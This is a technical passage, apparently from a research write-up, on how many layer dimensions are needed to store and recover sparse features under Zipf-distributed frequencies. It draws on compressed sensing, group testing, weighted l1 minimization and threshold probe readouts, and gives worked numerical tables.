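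The entropy returns once the decoder has to tolerate small disturbances. For identical features, Wu and Verdú bound how much their decoder can magnify a change in the activations, and the bound contains the factor

exp(Σ h(p_i)/(d − K)).

In the running example at α = 0, the factor is about 270,000 at a width of 20 and about 2.7 at a width of 135. This is an upper bound on the factor for a good decoder, and a better decoder might avoid the exponential growth. Still, it shows how a width near K can be enough in principle but far too small in practice. The noise-free limit is too optimistic to settle how frequencies affect a real layer.

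### When knowing more about the input saves nothing

Reeves and Gastpar ask whether knowing the distribution of the input reduces the number of measurements needed to find the support. Their prior information is about the strengths of active features. A fixed fraction Ω of the features is active, and the supports are uniform, so every feature is equally frequent. Without any knowledge of the strengths, Ω measurements per feature are necessary when the directions are chosen without regard to which features matter.

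They show that knowing the distribution of the strengths often doesn't reduce the number of measurements required. Their test uses a number θ between 0 and 1, which is 1 for a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and 0 for strengths that take only particular values. If θ is above a certain threshold, the required number of measurements is exactly the same whether or not the distribution is known. For exact recovery of very sparse supports, the threshold is about Ω²/e, or 4 × 10^−11 at Ω = 0.00001. For strengths uniform between 0 and 1, as in the networks of Elhage and colleagues, θ is about 0.18, which is far above this threshold, so knowing the distribution doesn't help.

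A prior on strengths differs from unequal frequencies, so this doesn't directly answer the question for power laws. It does agree with the calculation based on information dimension. Without noise, most of the width is needed to specify real-valued strengths, and better guesses about the support don't reduce that requirement.

With noise, frequencies do matter. Scarlett, Evans and Dey (2013), in *Compressed Sensing With Prior Information*, study a decoder that knows each p_i and must recover the support from noisy random measurements. They derive a sufficient number of measurements and a necessary number, and both depend on the average of h(p_i) over all features. The necessary number follows from the argument above that the entropy of the support can't exceed the capacity of the measurements. The two numbers grow at different rates, so the exact requirement remains open. But when frequencies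 are sufficiently unequal, the number that suffices for a decoder that knows them can grow more slowly than the number any decoder would need without knowing them.

Their simulations support the role of entropy. They divided the features into groups with different frequencies, with an average of four active features per group, and compared four arrangements with different average entropies. For two decoders that favour frequent features, the number of measurements needed to recover a given share of the active features was approximately linear in the average entropy. The relationship was weaker with more noise.

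However, the theorems don't cover the running example. Scarlett and colleagues assume a limited number of groups, each with an expected number of active features that grows without bound. They explicitly exclude large groups of features so rare that only a few are ever active at once. With K fixed at 10, every group in the tail of a power law is like this.

### Group testing as the Boolean case

Group testing is a closer match for Boolean features. It began with medical screening, where a laboratory pools samples from many people and tests whether anyone in the pool is infected. Each yes-or-no result provides at most one bit. In a layer, each dimension acts as a test that is on if any feature in a chosen group is active, and off otherwise.

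When features are equally frequent, the number of tests required is known precisely in many cases. Scarlett and Cevher (2015), in *Limits on Support Recovery with Probabilistic Models*, prove that about k log₂(m/k) tests are necessary and sufficient when k grows no faster than the cube root of m. This holds even if all the tests must be designed in advance. For k = 10 and a million features, the formula gives 166 tests.

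For unequal frequencies, the survey *Group Testing* (2019) compares every algorithm against Σ h(p_i), the entropy in bits, because the success probability can approach one only with at least that many tests. In the running example, this is about 181 tests at α = 0 and 115 at α = 1. The first figure is higher than 166 mainly because the formula k log₂(m/k) leaves out smaller terms.

*Group Testing with Prior Statistics* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2014) gives a version for a positive error probability P_e, in which the limit is (1 − P_e) · Σ h(p_i). This can't be right for every P_e. The proof assumes that the inputs a decoder gets wrong are no more uncertain than the average input, but a decoder can be designed to fail on the most uncertain ones. For example, with a million equally frequent features and K = 0.5, guessing that nothing is active requires no tests and is right 61% of the time,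 but the formula requires nearly seven tests at P_e = 0.4. The discrepancy is small in the running example if errors are rare.

If each test can depend on earlier results, their algorithm needs at most 2 · Σ h(p_i) + 6K tests on average, with h in bits. It splits the features into groups that each have about a 50% chance of containing an active one, then keeps dividing the groups that test positive. Common features end up in small groups and rare ones in large groups, much as a good code gives common words short codewords. The bound is about 421 tests at α = 0 and 289 at α = 1. *Group Testing with Non-identical Infection Probabilities* (Doger and Ulukus, 2021) reports simulations in which another adaptive procedure, which makes no errors, performs close to the entropy limit.

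A layer can't choose its second dimension after seeing the value of the first, so tests designed in advance are the better comparison. The guarantees for such tests are much weaker. The design by Li, Chan and colleagues needs more tests by a factor of order log m. A simpler design has a bound that depends only on K and m. With Li, Chan and colleagues' usual cut-off for common features, the leading term of their bound is smaller than the simpler design's only when the entropy is below about 4 bits per active feature, and at α = 1 the entropy is 11.5 bits. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a fixed set of tests can exploit Zipf's law in this example.

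Tests designed in advance are also subject to a second lower bound, which is sometimes stricter than the entropy. *Dynamic group testing to control and monitor disease progression in a population* (2021) derives this bound, which is of order m · p_min · log m, where p_min is the lowest frequency. The product m · p_min equals K when frequencies are equal but is only 0.7 at α = 1, so this bound matters least when frequencies are very unequal.

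Li, Chan and colleagues let their design skip a feature only if its frequency is at most P_e/(2m). For a million features and P_e = 1%, this cut-off is one input in 200 million. Even the rarest feature at α = 1 is more than 100 times as common, so their design has to test for every feature.

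## Recovery by a decoder that knows the frequencies

ℓ1 minimization, which avoids searching through supports, can use unequal frequencies if it penalizes rare features more heavily than common ones. In the running example, a decoder that does this needs about 40% less width under Zipf's law than under equal frequencies.

### Ordinary and weighted ℓ1 minimization

Of all the lists of strengths z_1, …, z_m that would produce the activations, ordinary ℓ1 minimization returns the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Weighted ℓ1 minimization returns the list with the smallest value of

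λ_1|z_1| + λ_2|z_2| + … + λ_m|z_m|,

where the weights λ_i are positive and larger for rarer features. Both are linear programs, which computers can solve efficiently. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them doubles every sum and leaves the smallest one where it was.

The earlier colour example, in which equal amounts of red, green and blue cancel, shows what the weights do. If green and blue are both active with strength 1, the candidates are (t, 1 + t, 1 + t) for every number t. Ordinary ℓ1 minimization returns (−1, 0, 0), a negative amount of red, because its absolute values sum to 1, while those of the correct answer, (0, 1, 1), sum to 2. With a weight of 3 on red, the wrong answer's sum rises to 3 and the decoder returns the correct one.

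The weight also causes errors when only red is active. The correct answer (1, 0, 0) now has a weighted sum of 3, so the decoder returns (0, −1, −1), which has a sum of 2. Suppose green and blue are each active on 10% of inputs and red on 0.1%, all independently. The weight corrects the output for inputs with green and blue but no red, about 1% of the total, and makes it wrong for inputs with red alone, 0.08% of the total. The decoder is right more often, but it never detects red, whereas ordinary ℓ1 minimization detects red on 81% of the inputs where it is active. Forbidding negative strengths would remove both errors in this small example, though not in general.

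*Weighted ℓ1 Minimization for Sparse Recovery with Prior Information* (Khajehnejad, Xu and colleagues, 2009) gives the general condition for success. Any competing answer differs from the true one by a list u_1, …, u_m that produces zero activations. Switching to the competing answer lowers the weighted sum over the active features by at most the sum of λ_i|u_i| over those features, and raises the weighted sum over the inactive features by the sum of λ_i|u_i| over the inactive ones. The decoder always returns the true answer if the increase is larger than the largest possible decrease for every such list.

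Ordinary ℓ1 minimization ignores feature frequencies, so it gains nothing from unequal ones when the directions are random Gaussian vectors. Every set of k directions has the same distribution, and the method weights all features equally, so swapping one active feature for another doesn't change the probability of failure. That probability depends on how many features are active, and the earlier calculation showed that Zipf's law hardly changes this number.

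### Two classes of features

Khajehnejad and colleagues analyse the simplest unequal case, in which the features fall into two known classes. Features in the first class are active with probability P_1, and those in the second with probability P_2. By symmetry, the best weights take only two values, one for each class, so the only free parameter is their ratio.

They find the required width geometrically. The lists whose weighted sum is at most 1 form a polytope with two corners for each feature, at distance 1/λ_i from the centre. After rescaling, the true list lies on a face of this polytope whose corners correspond to the active features. The lists that produce the same activations as the true list form a flat surface of dimension m − d through it. With Gaussian directions, this surface has a uniformly random orientation. Recovery fails if the surface cuts into the polytope.

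Classical results in geometry give the probability of such a cut as a sum over larger faces, where each term is the product of two angles. The angles depend only on how many corners a face has in each class, so Khajehnejad and colleagues group the faces by these numbers and count the faces in each group. For a fixed ratio d/m, each group's contribution grows or shrinks exponentially with m. The threshold is the smallest d/m at which all the contributions shrink. They repeat the calculation for many weight ratios to find the best one.

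*Analyzing Weighted ℓ1 Minimization for Sparse Recovery with Nonuniform Sparse Models* (Khajehnejad, Xu and colleagues, 2010) extends the method to any fixed number of classes. Its main example has two classes of equal size, with 30% of the features active in one and 5% in the other. The best weight for the sparser class is about 2.5 times the weight for the other class. The thresholds are the same for any distribution of feature strengths that is symmetric around zero.

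Both papers test the method on small problems with 200 features. In one test, the layer has 100 dimensions, half of the features have a frequency of 0.05, and the frequency of the other half varies. Weighted minimization recovers the features at frequencies where ordinary minimization fails, and the best weight changes with the frequency. The longer paper also applies the method to real data, the difference between satellite images of a rainforest taken in 1989 and 2000. The authors chose a weight of 2 for the half of each image with less forest, where they expected fewer changes, and this simple choice noticeably reduced the recovery error.

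Misra and Parrilo (2013), in *Weighted ℓ1-minimization for generalized non-uniform sparse model*, replace the classes with a curve that gives a feature's frequency as a function of its relative rank, i/m, and use a second curve for the weights. They prove that the failure probability falls exponentially with m whenever a certain quantity computed from the two curves is negative. The geometric calculation is accurate but gives little guidance on choosing weights, so they choose them by minimizing a simpler upper bound.

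This nearly covers power laws, but a fixed curve keeps the share of active features constant as m grows. In the running example, K stays at 10, so the share falls to zero. Misra and Parrilo also assume independent features, and they remark that weighted ℓ1 minimization is generally unsuitable when features are correlated.

### The cost of one feature

A different approach calculates separately how much each feature adds to the required width. It uses the statistical dimension, which Amelunxen, Lotz, McCoy and Tropp introduced in *Living on the Edge* (2014). The statistical dimension measures the size of a cone and equals the ordinary dimension when the cone is a subspace. Here the cone contains every direction in which a small change to the true list would lower the weighted sum. With Gaussian feature directions, recovery usually succeeds if d is larger than the cone's statistical dimension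 and usually fails if d is smaller.

The formula bounds the statistical dimension by an expected squared distance. Each feature i has a standard normal random number g and a threshold t_i, which is the feature's weight times a scale factor common to all features. An active feature contributes the squared distance from g to t_i, or to −t_i if its strength is negative, and this averages 1 + t_i² in either case. An inactive feature contributes the squared distance from g to the interval between −t_i and t_i, which is (|g| − t_i)² if |g| exceeds t_i and zero otherwise.

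Feature i is active with probability p_i, so its average contribution is

p_i(1 + t_i²) + (1 − p_i) · E[(|g| − t_i)₊²],

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. Since the weights can all be different, each t_i can be chosen separately to make its feature's contribution as small as possible. The smallest value is the cost of a feature of frequency p:

C(p) = min over t of p(1 + t²) + (1 − p) · E[(|g| − t)₊²].

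The required width is therefore about C(p_1) + C(p_2) + … + C(p_m).

Tanaka and Raymond (2010), in *Optimal incorporation of sparsity information by weighted ℓ1 optimization*, had already found the same rule by another route, the replica method from statistical physics. Their version is easier to compute. Let φ be the standard normal density and Q(t) the probability that g exceeds t. Then the best t satisfies

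p/(1 − p) = 2(φ(t)/t − Q(t)), and C(p) = p + 2(1 − p)Q(t).

The second equation means that the total width equals the expected number of active features plus the expected number of inactive features for which random noise exceeds the threshold t_i.

The replica method relies on assumptions that Tanaka and Raymond could not verify rigorously, so they checked the result by simulation. They used two classes of equal size with frequencies 0.8 and 0.2, ran a million trials at each of several problem sizes, and extrapolated to infinite size. The simulated thresholds were 0.74273 dimensions per feature with the best weights and 0.83132 with equal weights, compared with predictions of 0.74272 and 0.83130.

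The formula also agrees with the results of Khajehnejad and colleagues for classes of features. For frequencies of 0.3 and 0.05, it gives a best weight ratio of about 2.0, while they found about 2.5. Using 2.5 raises the required width by less than 1%. In their test with 100 dimensions, the formula predicts that ordinary minimization works until the varying frequency reaches about 0.34, and weighted minimization until about 0.45.

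The next table gives numerical values of C(p), calculated from the two equations.

| Frequency p | Best t | C(p) | C(p)/p | 2p log(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.994 | 1.1 | 0.190 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.831 | 1.7 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.329 | 3.3 | 0.461 |
| 0.01 | 1.95 | 0.0612 | 6.1 | 0.0921 |
| 0.001 | 2.63 | 0.00946 | 9.5 | 0.0138 |
| 0.0001 | 3.24 | 0.00131 | 13.1 | 0.00184 |
| 0.00001 | 3.78 | 0.000170 | 17.0 | 0.000230 |
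| 0.000001 | 4.27 | 0.0000209 | 20.9 | 0.0000276 |

As p approaches 1, the best t falls to zero and the width a feature needs approaches one dimension, the same as giving it a dimension of its own. Khajehnejad and colleagues prove a matching result when some features are known to be active. Each of those features adds one dimension to the required width, and the rest need the same width as they would alone.

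As p approaches 0, the ratio of C(p) to 2p log(1/p) approaches 1, but very slowly. When p is one in a million, 2p log(1/p) is still about a third too high, and for very common features it is too low. Simple published bounds can overshoot by more. *Compressed Sensing with Prior Information: Optimal Strategies, Geometry, and Bounds* (Mota, Deligiannis and Rodrigues, 2014) uses the bound 2k log(m/k) + 7k/5 + 1 for ordinary ℓ1 minimization. For 70 active features out of 1,000, this bound gives 472 dimensions, while the numerical formula gives 258.

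### Why unequal frequencies can only help

For a fixed t, the expression inside the minimum is a straight line in p. The minimum of straight lines is concave, so C is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the total number of dimensions needed for m features with a fixed K is therefore highest when all the frequencies are equal. Two features of frequency 0.5 together need 1.66 dimensions, while two with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 need only 1.32.

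Tanaka and Raymond make the same argument. They also point out that the total is the number of dimensions the classes would need if the layer stored each class in separate dimensions and a decoder recovered each one alone. Oymak, Khajehnejad and Hassibi (2012), in *Recovery Threshold for Optimal Weight ℓ1 Minimization*, prove for two classes that a decoder with the best weights never needs more dimensions than this total, and their results indicate that it needs exactly this many. If so, a layer that mixes common and rare features in the same dimensions needs as many dimensions as one that splits them between the classes in the right proportion, provided that the decoder uses the right weights.

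### The running example

The table gives the approximate widths for a million features with K = 10. The first row applies to an input with ten active features. The other two rows are sums over all million features.

| Required width | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ℓ1 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Weighted ℓ1, best weights | 170 | 165 | 101 |
| Leading term, Σ 2p_i log(1/p_i) | 230 | 224 | 140 |

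The required width falls by 3% at α = 0.5 and 40% at α = 1. These reductions are close to those in entropy because the leading term equals 2K log(M/K), where M is the effective number of features. Most of the remaining width at α = 1 goes to features of medium or low frequency. The ten most common features account for 2.0 of the ten active features on an average input and require only 4.6 dimensions, while the rarest 900,000 account for 1.6 and require 31.

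Unequal frequencies change the number of features that fit much more than they change the width needed. With 170 dimensions, K = 10 and equal frequencies, the decoder can handle a million features. At α = 0.5 it can handle about 1.35 million, and at α = 1 (Zipf's law) nearly two billion. The rarest of those two billion would be active on one input in four billion. Features this rare add very little to the width needed or to what the layer represents on a typical input.

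The table assumes that strengths can be positive or negative. Boolean features are never negative, so a decoder that knows this only has to guard against noise in one direction. Halving the second term of the cost formula accounts for this and lowers the widths to about 158 at α = 0 and 92 at α = 1.

These widths are thresholds for an average input, and inputs with more active features need wider layers. About 99% of inputs have at most 18 active features, for which ordinary ℓ1 minimization needs about 287 dimensions. With the best weights for α = 1, the required width also depends on which features are active, and about 190 dimensions are enough for 99% of inputs. A reliable layer should be some tens of dimensions wider than these thresholds, because recovery goes from usually failing to usually succeeding over a range of widths.

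An active rare feature also requires more width than an active common one. With the α = 1 weights, activating the most common feature on a given input raises the required width by about 0.4 dimensions, and activating the rarest raises it by about 20. A layer just wide enough for the average input will therefore fail most often on inputs with rare features. If every feature needs high recall, the layer must be wide enough for those inputs.

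The thresholds of 170 and 101 may not be exact. The distance formula is a proven upper bound on the statistical dimension, but the published bound on its error for ordinary ℓ1 minimization is 2√(m/k), or about 630 here. The theorem alone therefore can't rule out a lower threshold. Tanaka and Raymond's simulations suggest that the formula is accurate, but the features in them were active far more often than those here.

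### Wrong frequency estimates

A decoder rarely has the exact frequencies. Suppose it uses q for a feature whose true frequency is p. It then uses the t that is best for q, and its loss is the value at p of the tangent to the curve C at q. Small errors in the frequency therefore add very little loss, because the tangent is close to the curve near q.

The direction of an error matters when the error is large. The next table shows the width needed for a feature with a true frequency of 0.00001, relative to the width needed with the right weight. It assumes that only a few features have wrong weights, so the common scale factor stays the same.

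| Assumed frequency | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (100 times too high) | 9.5 |
| 0.0001 (10 times too high) | 1.64 |
| 0.00001 (correct) | 1 |
| 0.000001 (10 times too low) | 1.14 |
| 0.0000001 (100 times too low) | 1.37 |

An estimate of a feature's frequency that is too high lowers the feature's threshold, so noise exceeds that threshold more often on the many inputs where the feature is inactive. An estimate that is too low matters only when the feature is active, but if the estimate for a rare feature is 100 times too low, each input that contains the feature still needs about 8 more dimensions. An estimate of zero would give the feature an infinite weight, so the decoder would never detect it.

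The decoder can also have the right set of frequencies but assign them to the wrong features. If it applies the weights for α = 1 to features in random order, the average required width is about 190, 12% more than with equal weights. Assigning the weights correctly reduces the width by 40% relative to equal weights. Rough knowledge of which features are common is therefore worth using even if much of it is wrong.

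The exact shape of the weights matters less. The best t grows roughly as √(2 log(1/p)) for rare features. Scarlett and colleagues proposed weights of log(1/p_i), which Mota and colleagues mention in their survey of earlier work. These weights differ more between common and rare features than the best ones do. At α = 1 they require a width of roughly 110, which is most of the way from 170 to 101.

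Other guarantees apply to a decoder that is given a list of features estimated to be active on the current input. *Recovering compressively sampled signals using partial support information* (Friedlander, Mansour and colleagues, 2012) shows that if at least half of the listed features are active, weighted ℓ1 minimization is stable and robust under weaker conditions than the ordinary version needs. Frequencies alone almost never provide such a list. At α = 1, only the most common feature is active on more than half of inputs, and at α = 0.5 no feature is.

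*Weighted ℓ1-Minimization for Sparse Recovery under Arbitrary Prior Information* (Needell, Saab and Woolf, 2016) allows any number of different weights, which suits a decoder with several lists of varying accuracy. This setting is closer to a power law, since each range of ranks could be a list with its own accuracy, but the accuracies would be tiny for almost all the ranges.

The concavity of C implies some reduction in width whenever frequencies differ, which is consistent with the 50% accuracy condition. The conditions given by Friedlander and colleagues are sufficient for recovery but not necessary, so weights can still help when the conditions don't hold. The formula for the typical width applies to random supports and random directions, and it can include small improvements that a general guarantee misses.

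Khajehnejad and colleagues also consider inputs that don't match the assumed model. If the layer is wide enough for every support that fits the assumed class frequencies, the recovery error is at most a constant times the weighted size of the part of the input that doesn't fit. A few unexpected active features therefore cause a limited error. This guarantee requires a larger width than the thresholds above for random supports.

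A decoder that has no frequency estimates may be able to use the input itself to guess which features are active. Khajehnejad and colleagues first run ordinary ℓ1 minimization and take the features with the k largest strengths as a rough guess at the active set. They then run a weighted version that penalizes the other features more heavily. With 200 features, 112 dimensions and Gaussian strengths, the decoder could recover 55 active features instead of 45. The method relies on some active features being stronger than others, so the result may not carry over to Boolean features, which all have the same strength when active.

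### Networks don't solve linear programs

A network has no obvious way to run ℓ1 minimization between layers, so a million features may be recoverable in principle from 170 dimensions but useless to the rest of the network.

One reply is that simple repeated steps can solve the same problem, as in the standard method of iterative soft thresholding. This method starts with every estimated strength at zero. It computes the difference between the true activations and those that the current estimate would produce, takes the dot product of this difference with each feature's direction, and adds a fraction of the result to that feature's estimated strength. It then moves each strength towards zero by an amount proportional to λ_i, stopping at zero, and repeats these updates. Each round consists of matrix multiplications followed by a threshold, much like the operations in a neural network. The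 frequencies affect only the size of each threshold, which training could adjust.

However, each estimate is a list of a million numbers, so a network that followed this method directly would need a million neurons for every repetition. That would defeat the purpose of storing the features in 170 dimensions. The network might keep the estimates in superposition too, but interference between them would then add errors at each step, and none of the theorems above covers that case.

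The decoder also doesn't have to be part of the network. Researchers can record a model's activations and run any algorithm on them, including a linear program. The threshold is then an estimate of what they could recover if they knew the feature directions and the approximate frequencies. But learning a million directions from data is itself hard, and real directions may be less random than the theory assumes.

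The ℓ1 thresholds show how much an efficient decoder can gain from knowing the frequencies. The whole gain comes from giving each feature its own threshold, which a one-step readout can also do. The ℓ1 thresholds aren't limits on all decoders, since the noiseless calculations allow recovery with about 19 dimensions.

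## Reading features with a linear probe and a threshold

The next layer can apply a linear probe with a threshold in one step. This readout needs more width than ℓ1 minimization, and unequal frequencies affect it differently. If rare features must be read as precisely as common ones, a Zipf distribution increases the required width, unless the layer adapts its thresholds or directions to the frequencies.

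### The sharp width at equal frequencies

Li and colleagues calculate the width for k active features drawn uniformly from m, with random Gaussian directions. As k and m/k grow, a threshold readout goes from almost always making an error to almost always getting the whole support right at

d = k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log(m − k)))².

The two square roots come from the two groups of features that the threshold has to separate. The interference on each reading is roughly normal with standard deviation σ = √(k/d), and the largest of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. The highest reading among the m − k inactive features is therefore about σ√(2 log(m − k)). Active features have readings around 1, so the lowest of the k is about 1 − σ√(2 log k). A threshold fits between the groups only if σ(√(2 log(m − k)) + √(2 log k)) < 1, which rearranges to the formula.

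For ten active features out of a million, the square roots are 2.15 and 5.26, and the width is 548. The theorem describes a limit, so it is only a guide at k = 10. Under the normal distribution, a layer of this width should get the whole support right on about four inputs in five. Li and colleagues also simulated 1,024 active features out of about 10^12. With 164,032 dimensions, 28% more than the formula gives, the readout was completely correct in 4,056 of 4,096 trials.

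At a width of 548, the best threshold is about 0.71. It is closer to the active readings because there are far more inactive features, so their most extreme readings fall further from their average. With the threshold halfway, at 1/2, the inactive features alone determine the required width, which rises to 8k log(m − k), or 1,105. At a fixed width d much larger than k log k, the best threshold can handle up to about exp(d/(2k)) features, while the halfway threshold can handle only about exp(d/(8k)), the fourth root of that.

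The logarithm of m matters only because every feature must be read correctly. Li and colleagues show that the fraction of wrong readings goes to zero as d/k grows, however many features there are. This guarantee is weak, because a decoder that reports every feature as absent is also right about nearly all of them.

### A guarantee for a given set of directions

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a result for any fixed set of directions, assuming that each feature is active independently with the same probability p. Their threshold for feature i is

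½‖w_i‖² + p · (the sum of ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ over all other features j).

The first term is half the signal and the second is the average interference. With these thresholds, the readout gets the whole support right with probability at least 1 − ε if

p‖W‖² ≤ a/(8 log(2m/ε)) − μ/6,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input, a is the smallest squared length of any direction, and μ is the size of the largest overlap between two directions. For evenly spread directions of length one, ‖W‖² is m/d. If μ is negligible, the condition becomes d ≥ 8K log(2m/ε), with the same factor of 8 as the halfway threshold.

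In the running example, μ isn't negligible. For ε = 1%, the condition requires roughly 36,000 dimensions with random feature directions, and about 2,900 even if all overlaps were as small as geometry allows. The extra term comes from Bernstein's inequality, the bound on sums of random numbers used in the proof, which accounts for the possibility that a few active features have unusually large overlaps. The theorem also covers readouts that must approximate a feature's value. Requiring every output to be within 0.1 of the true value multiplies the required width by at least 100.

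### Why rare features need a wider layer

If feature directions are random unit vectors, each active feature, whether common or rare, adds 1/d on average to the variance of the interference on a given probe. So when frequencies differ, the variance is about K/d, where K is the average number of active features.

Better probes can't reduce the average overlap much. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) show that when linear probes are scaled to respond to their own feature with strength 1, their mean squared response to other features is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), which is close to 1/d when m is much larger than d. Seven random sets of directions came within 0.05% of this bound. In 40 matrices from trained models and sparse autoencoders (networks trained to find feature directions), the best probes were 0.6% to 20% above it.

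With a halfway threshold, an inactive feature causes a false alarm when its interference exceeds 1/2. The probability of this is at most exp(−d/(8K)), and it is the same for common and rare features. Suppose we want feature i's false-alarm rate to be at most δp_i, so that there are at most δ false alarms per true occurrence. Then the layer needs

d ≥ 8K log(1/(δp_i)).

With δ = 0.1, this gives a precision of at least 91% if the probe misses almost no occurrences. The rarest feature determines the required width, which in the running example is 1,105 at α = 0, 1,161 at α = 0.5 and 1,319 at α = 1. The width at α = 0 equals the one from Li and colleagues' halfway formula because 1/(δp) happens to equal m when K = 10 and δ = 0.1.

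The increase comes from the precision requirement. If we only require a small expected number of errors per input, the width for equal frequencies is still enough, by the earlier symmetry argument.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues' threshold suggests a way to reduce the required width slightly. With unequal frequencies, the average interference on feature i is the sum of p_j⟨w_i, w_j⟩ over the other features j. Including this average in the threshold leaves only the variation around it, to which each feature contributes in proportion to p_j(1 − p_j) instead of p_j. At α = 1, these terms add up to 9.2 instead of 10, because the most common features are active so often that much of their interference is constant. The width falls from 1,319 to about 1,214.

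### How many features are readable at a given width

Solving the condition for p_i shows which features a layer of width d can read at the required precision. Under a power law with α above zero, these are the features up to rank

(δp_1)^(1/α) · exp(d/(8Kα)),

where p_1 is the frequency of the most common feature. Multiplying the number of readable features by e takes 80 more dimensions at α = 1 but only 40 at α = 0.5. The table gives approximate numbers, assuming that all million features are stored and can interfere.

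| Width | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 120 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 18,000 | 19,000 |
| 1,110 | 1,000,000 | 280,000 | 74,000 |
| 1,200 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 227,000 |
| 1,320 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

A larger α therefore reduces the number of readable features when the layer is wide enough to read all of them at equal frequencies. In narrower layers, a larger α increases the number. At 1,000 dimensions, no feature reaches the required precision at α = 0, because all of them are slightly too rare. The readable features also cover more of the activity when α is larger. At this width, they account for 72% of all activity at α = 1 and 13% at α = 0.5.

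Features still take up width when they aren't being read. Li and colleagues prove this for equal frequencies by adding independent Gaussian content to the activations. The total activity, including that of unread features, determines the size of the interference, while the logarithms depend only on the features being read. Suppose that at α = 1 the next layer reads only the 10,000 most common features. By the rule above, reading them requires 950 dimensions if the other 990,000 features remain in the activations, and 646 if they don't.

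### A threshold for each feature

The halfway threshold is wasteful for rare features because it makes misses as unlikely as false alarms. At α = 1 and a width of 1,319, a feature active on one input in 1.4 million would be missed far less than once per million occurrences. Raising its threshold would prevent more false alarms but cause a few more misses.

Bayes' rule gives the threshold that minimizes the total number of errors. If the interference is normal with variance σ² = K/d, a reading r multiplies the odds that the feature is active by exp((r − ½)/σ²). The feature is more likely active than not when r exceeds

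½ + σ² log((1 − p_i)/p_i).

The logarithm is the log-odds against the feature being active, so rarer features get higher thresholds. In a network, the threshold is the bias of the neuron that reads the feature, and training can set each bias separately. When features are equally frequent, this formula agrees with Li and colleagues' best common threshold at the sharp width.

To compare widths, suppose that every feature must have a recall of at least 90%, with the same limit on false alarms as before. The required width is then

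K(√(2 log(1/(δp_i))) + √(2 log 10))²

for the rarest feature. This gives 548 dimensions at α = 0, 567 at α = 0.5 and 622 at α = 1. At α = 1, the thresholds range from 0.49 for the most common feature to 0.73 for the rarest.

Separate thresholds therefore halve the width in this example, and for extremely rare features they could reduce it by a factor of up to four. But most of the reduction comes from moving the threshold away from 1/2, which also helps at equal frequencies. The rarest feature still sets the width, and Zipf's law still increases it by about 14%.

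### Longer directions for rarer features

A layer can also strengthen a rare feature's signal by giving the feature a longer direction vector. The feature then causes more interference when it is active, but it is seldom active, so this adds little to the average interference.

Let feature i have length ℓ_i, and let its probe have length one. The signal is then ℓ_i and the average variance of the interference is V/d, where V is the sum of p_jℓ_j² over all features. With a threshold halfway up the signal, feature i has few enough false alarms if

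ℓ_i² · d ≥ 8V log(1/(δp_i)).

If ℓ_i² is proportional to log(1/(δp_i)), all features reach this limit at the same width:

d = 8 Σ p_i log(1/(δp_i)).

No other choice of lengths allows a smaller width. If we multiply each feature's condition by p_i and add the results, V appears on both sides. Dividing by V then gives the same width as a lower limit.

The change replaces the logarithm for the rarest feature with a frequency-weighted average over all features. The result equals 8K log(M/(δK)), where M is the effective number of features from the entropy calculation. At α = 1, it is 743 dimensions, compared with 1,319 for equal lengths. The rarest feature's direction is about 2.5 times as long as the most common feature's.

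Lengths and thresholds can both be set separately for each feature. If each feature has its own threshold and needs 90% recall, the best squared lengths are proportional to (√(2 log(1/(δp_i))) + √(2 log 10))². The table compares all four arrangements. The first and third rows use halfway thresholds, which have much higher recall.

| Required width | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lengths, halfway thresholds | 1,105 | 1,161 | 1,319 |
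| Equal lengths, separate thresholds | 548 | 567 | 622 |
| Adjusted lengths, halfway thresholds | 1,105 | 1,081 | 743 |
| Adjusted lengths, separate thresholds | 548 | 539 | 412 |

With adjusted lengths, Zipf's law lowers the required width by 25% to 33%, whereas with equal lengths it raises the width. At α = 0.5 the effect is small in both cases. These calculations are for random directions and don't show that training would produce such lengths.

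### Probes that avoid common features

A one-step readout is inefficient for very common features. With equal lengths and halfway thresholds at α = 1, the most common feature causes so much interference that it accounts for 92 of the 1,319 dimensions, although it could be given a single dimension of its own. ℓ1 minimization avoids this problem because no feature requires more than about one dimension.

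The layer could give each of the s most common features its own dimension and store the rest in the other d − s. At α = 1, the best s is 91, which lowers the total from 1,319 to about 943. With adjusted lengths, the best s is 34, which lowers the total from 743 to about 682. At α = 0.5, no feature is common enough to justify its own dimension.

The same saving is possible without reserved dimensions. If all features have random directions, we can choose a probe for a rare feature that is perpendicular to the directions of the 91 most common features. The probe loses a little signal, because part of the rare feature's direction lies in the span of those 91 directions, but it no longer picks up interference from those features. Together these effects give the same width of 943.

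Borobia and colleagues derive the best probe for a given set of directions, the one with the smallest mean squared response to other features. Their floor doesn't rule out this saving because it weights all other features equally. If their formula weighted each feature by its frequency, the best probe would overlap more with rare features so that it could overlap less with common ones.

### Variation in the number of active features

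All these widths are calculated using the average variance of the interference. On an input with n active features the variance is n/d, and false alarms become much more frequent as n grows. At α = 0 and a width of 1,105, the false-alarm rate is about 0.07 in a million on inputs with exactly ten active features, but 2.6 in a million averaged over all inputs. About four fifths of the false alarms come from the 8% of inputs with 15 or more active features.

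The average rate is therefore 2.6 times the limit, and precision is about 80% instead of 91%. At α = 1 and a width of 1,319, the rarest feature has a precision of about 63%. The next table gives approximate widths that restore a precision of 91% for every feature when the false-alarm rate is averaged over the number of active features.

| Required width, halfway thresholds | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
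|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lengths | 1,230 | 1,320 | 1,550 |
| Adjusted lengths | 1,230 | 1,230 | 940 |

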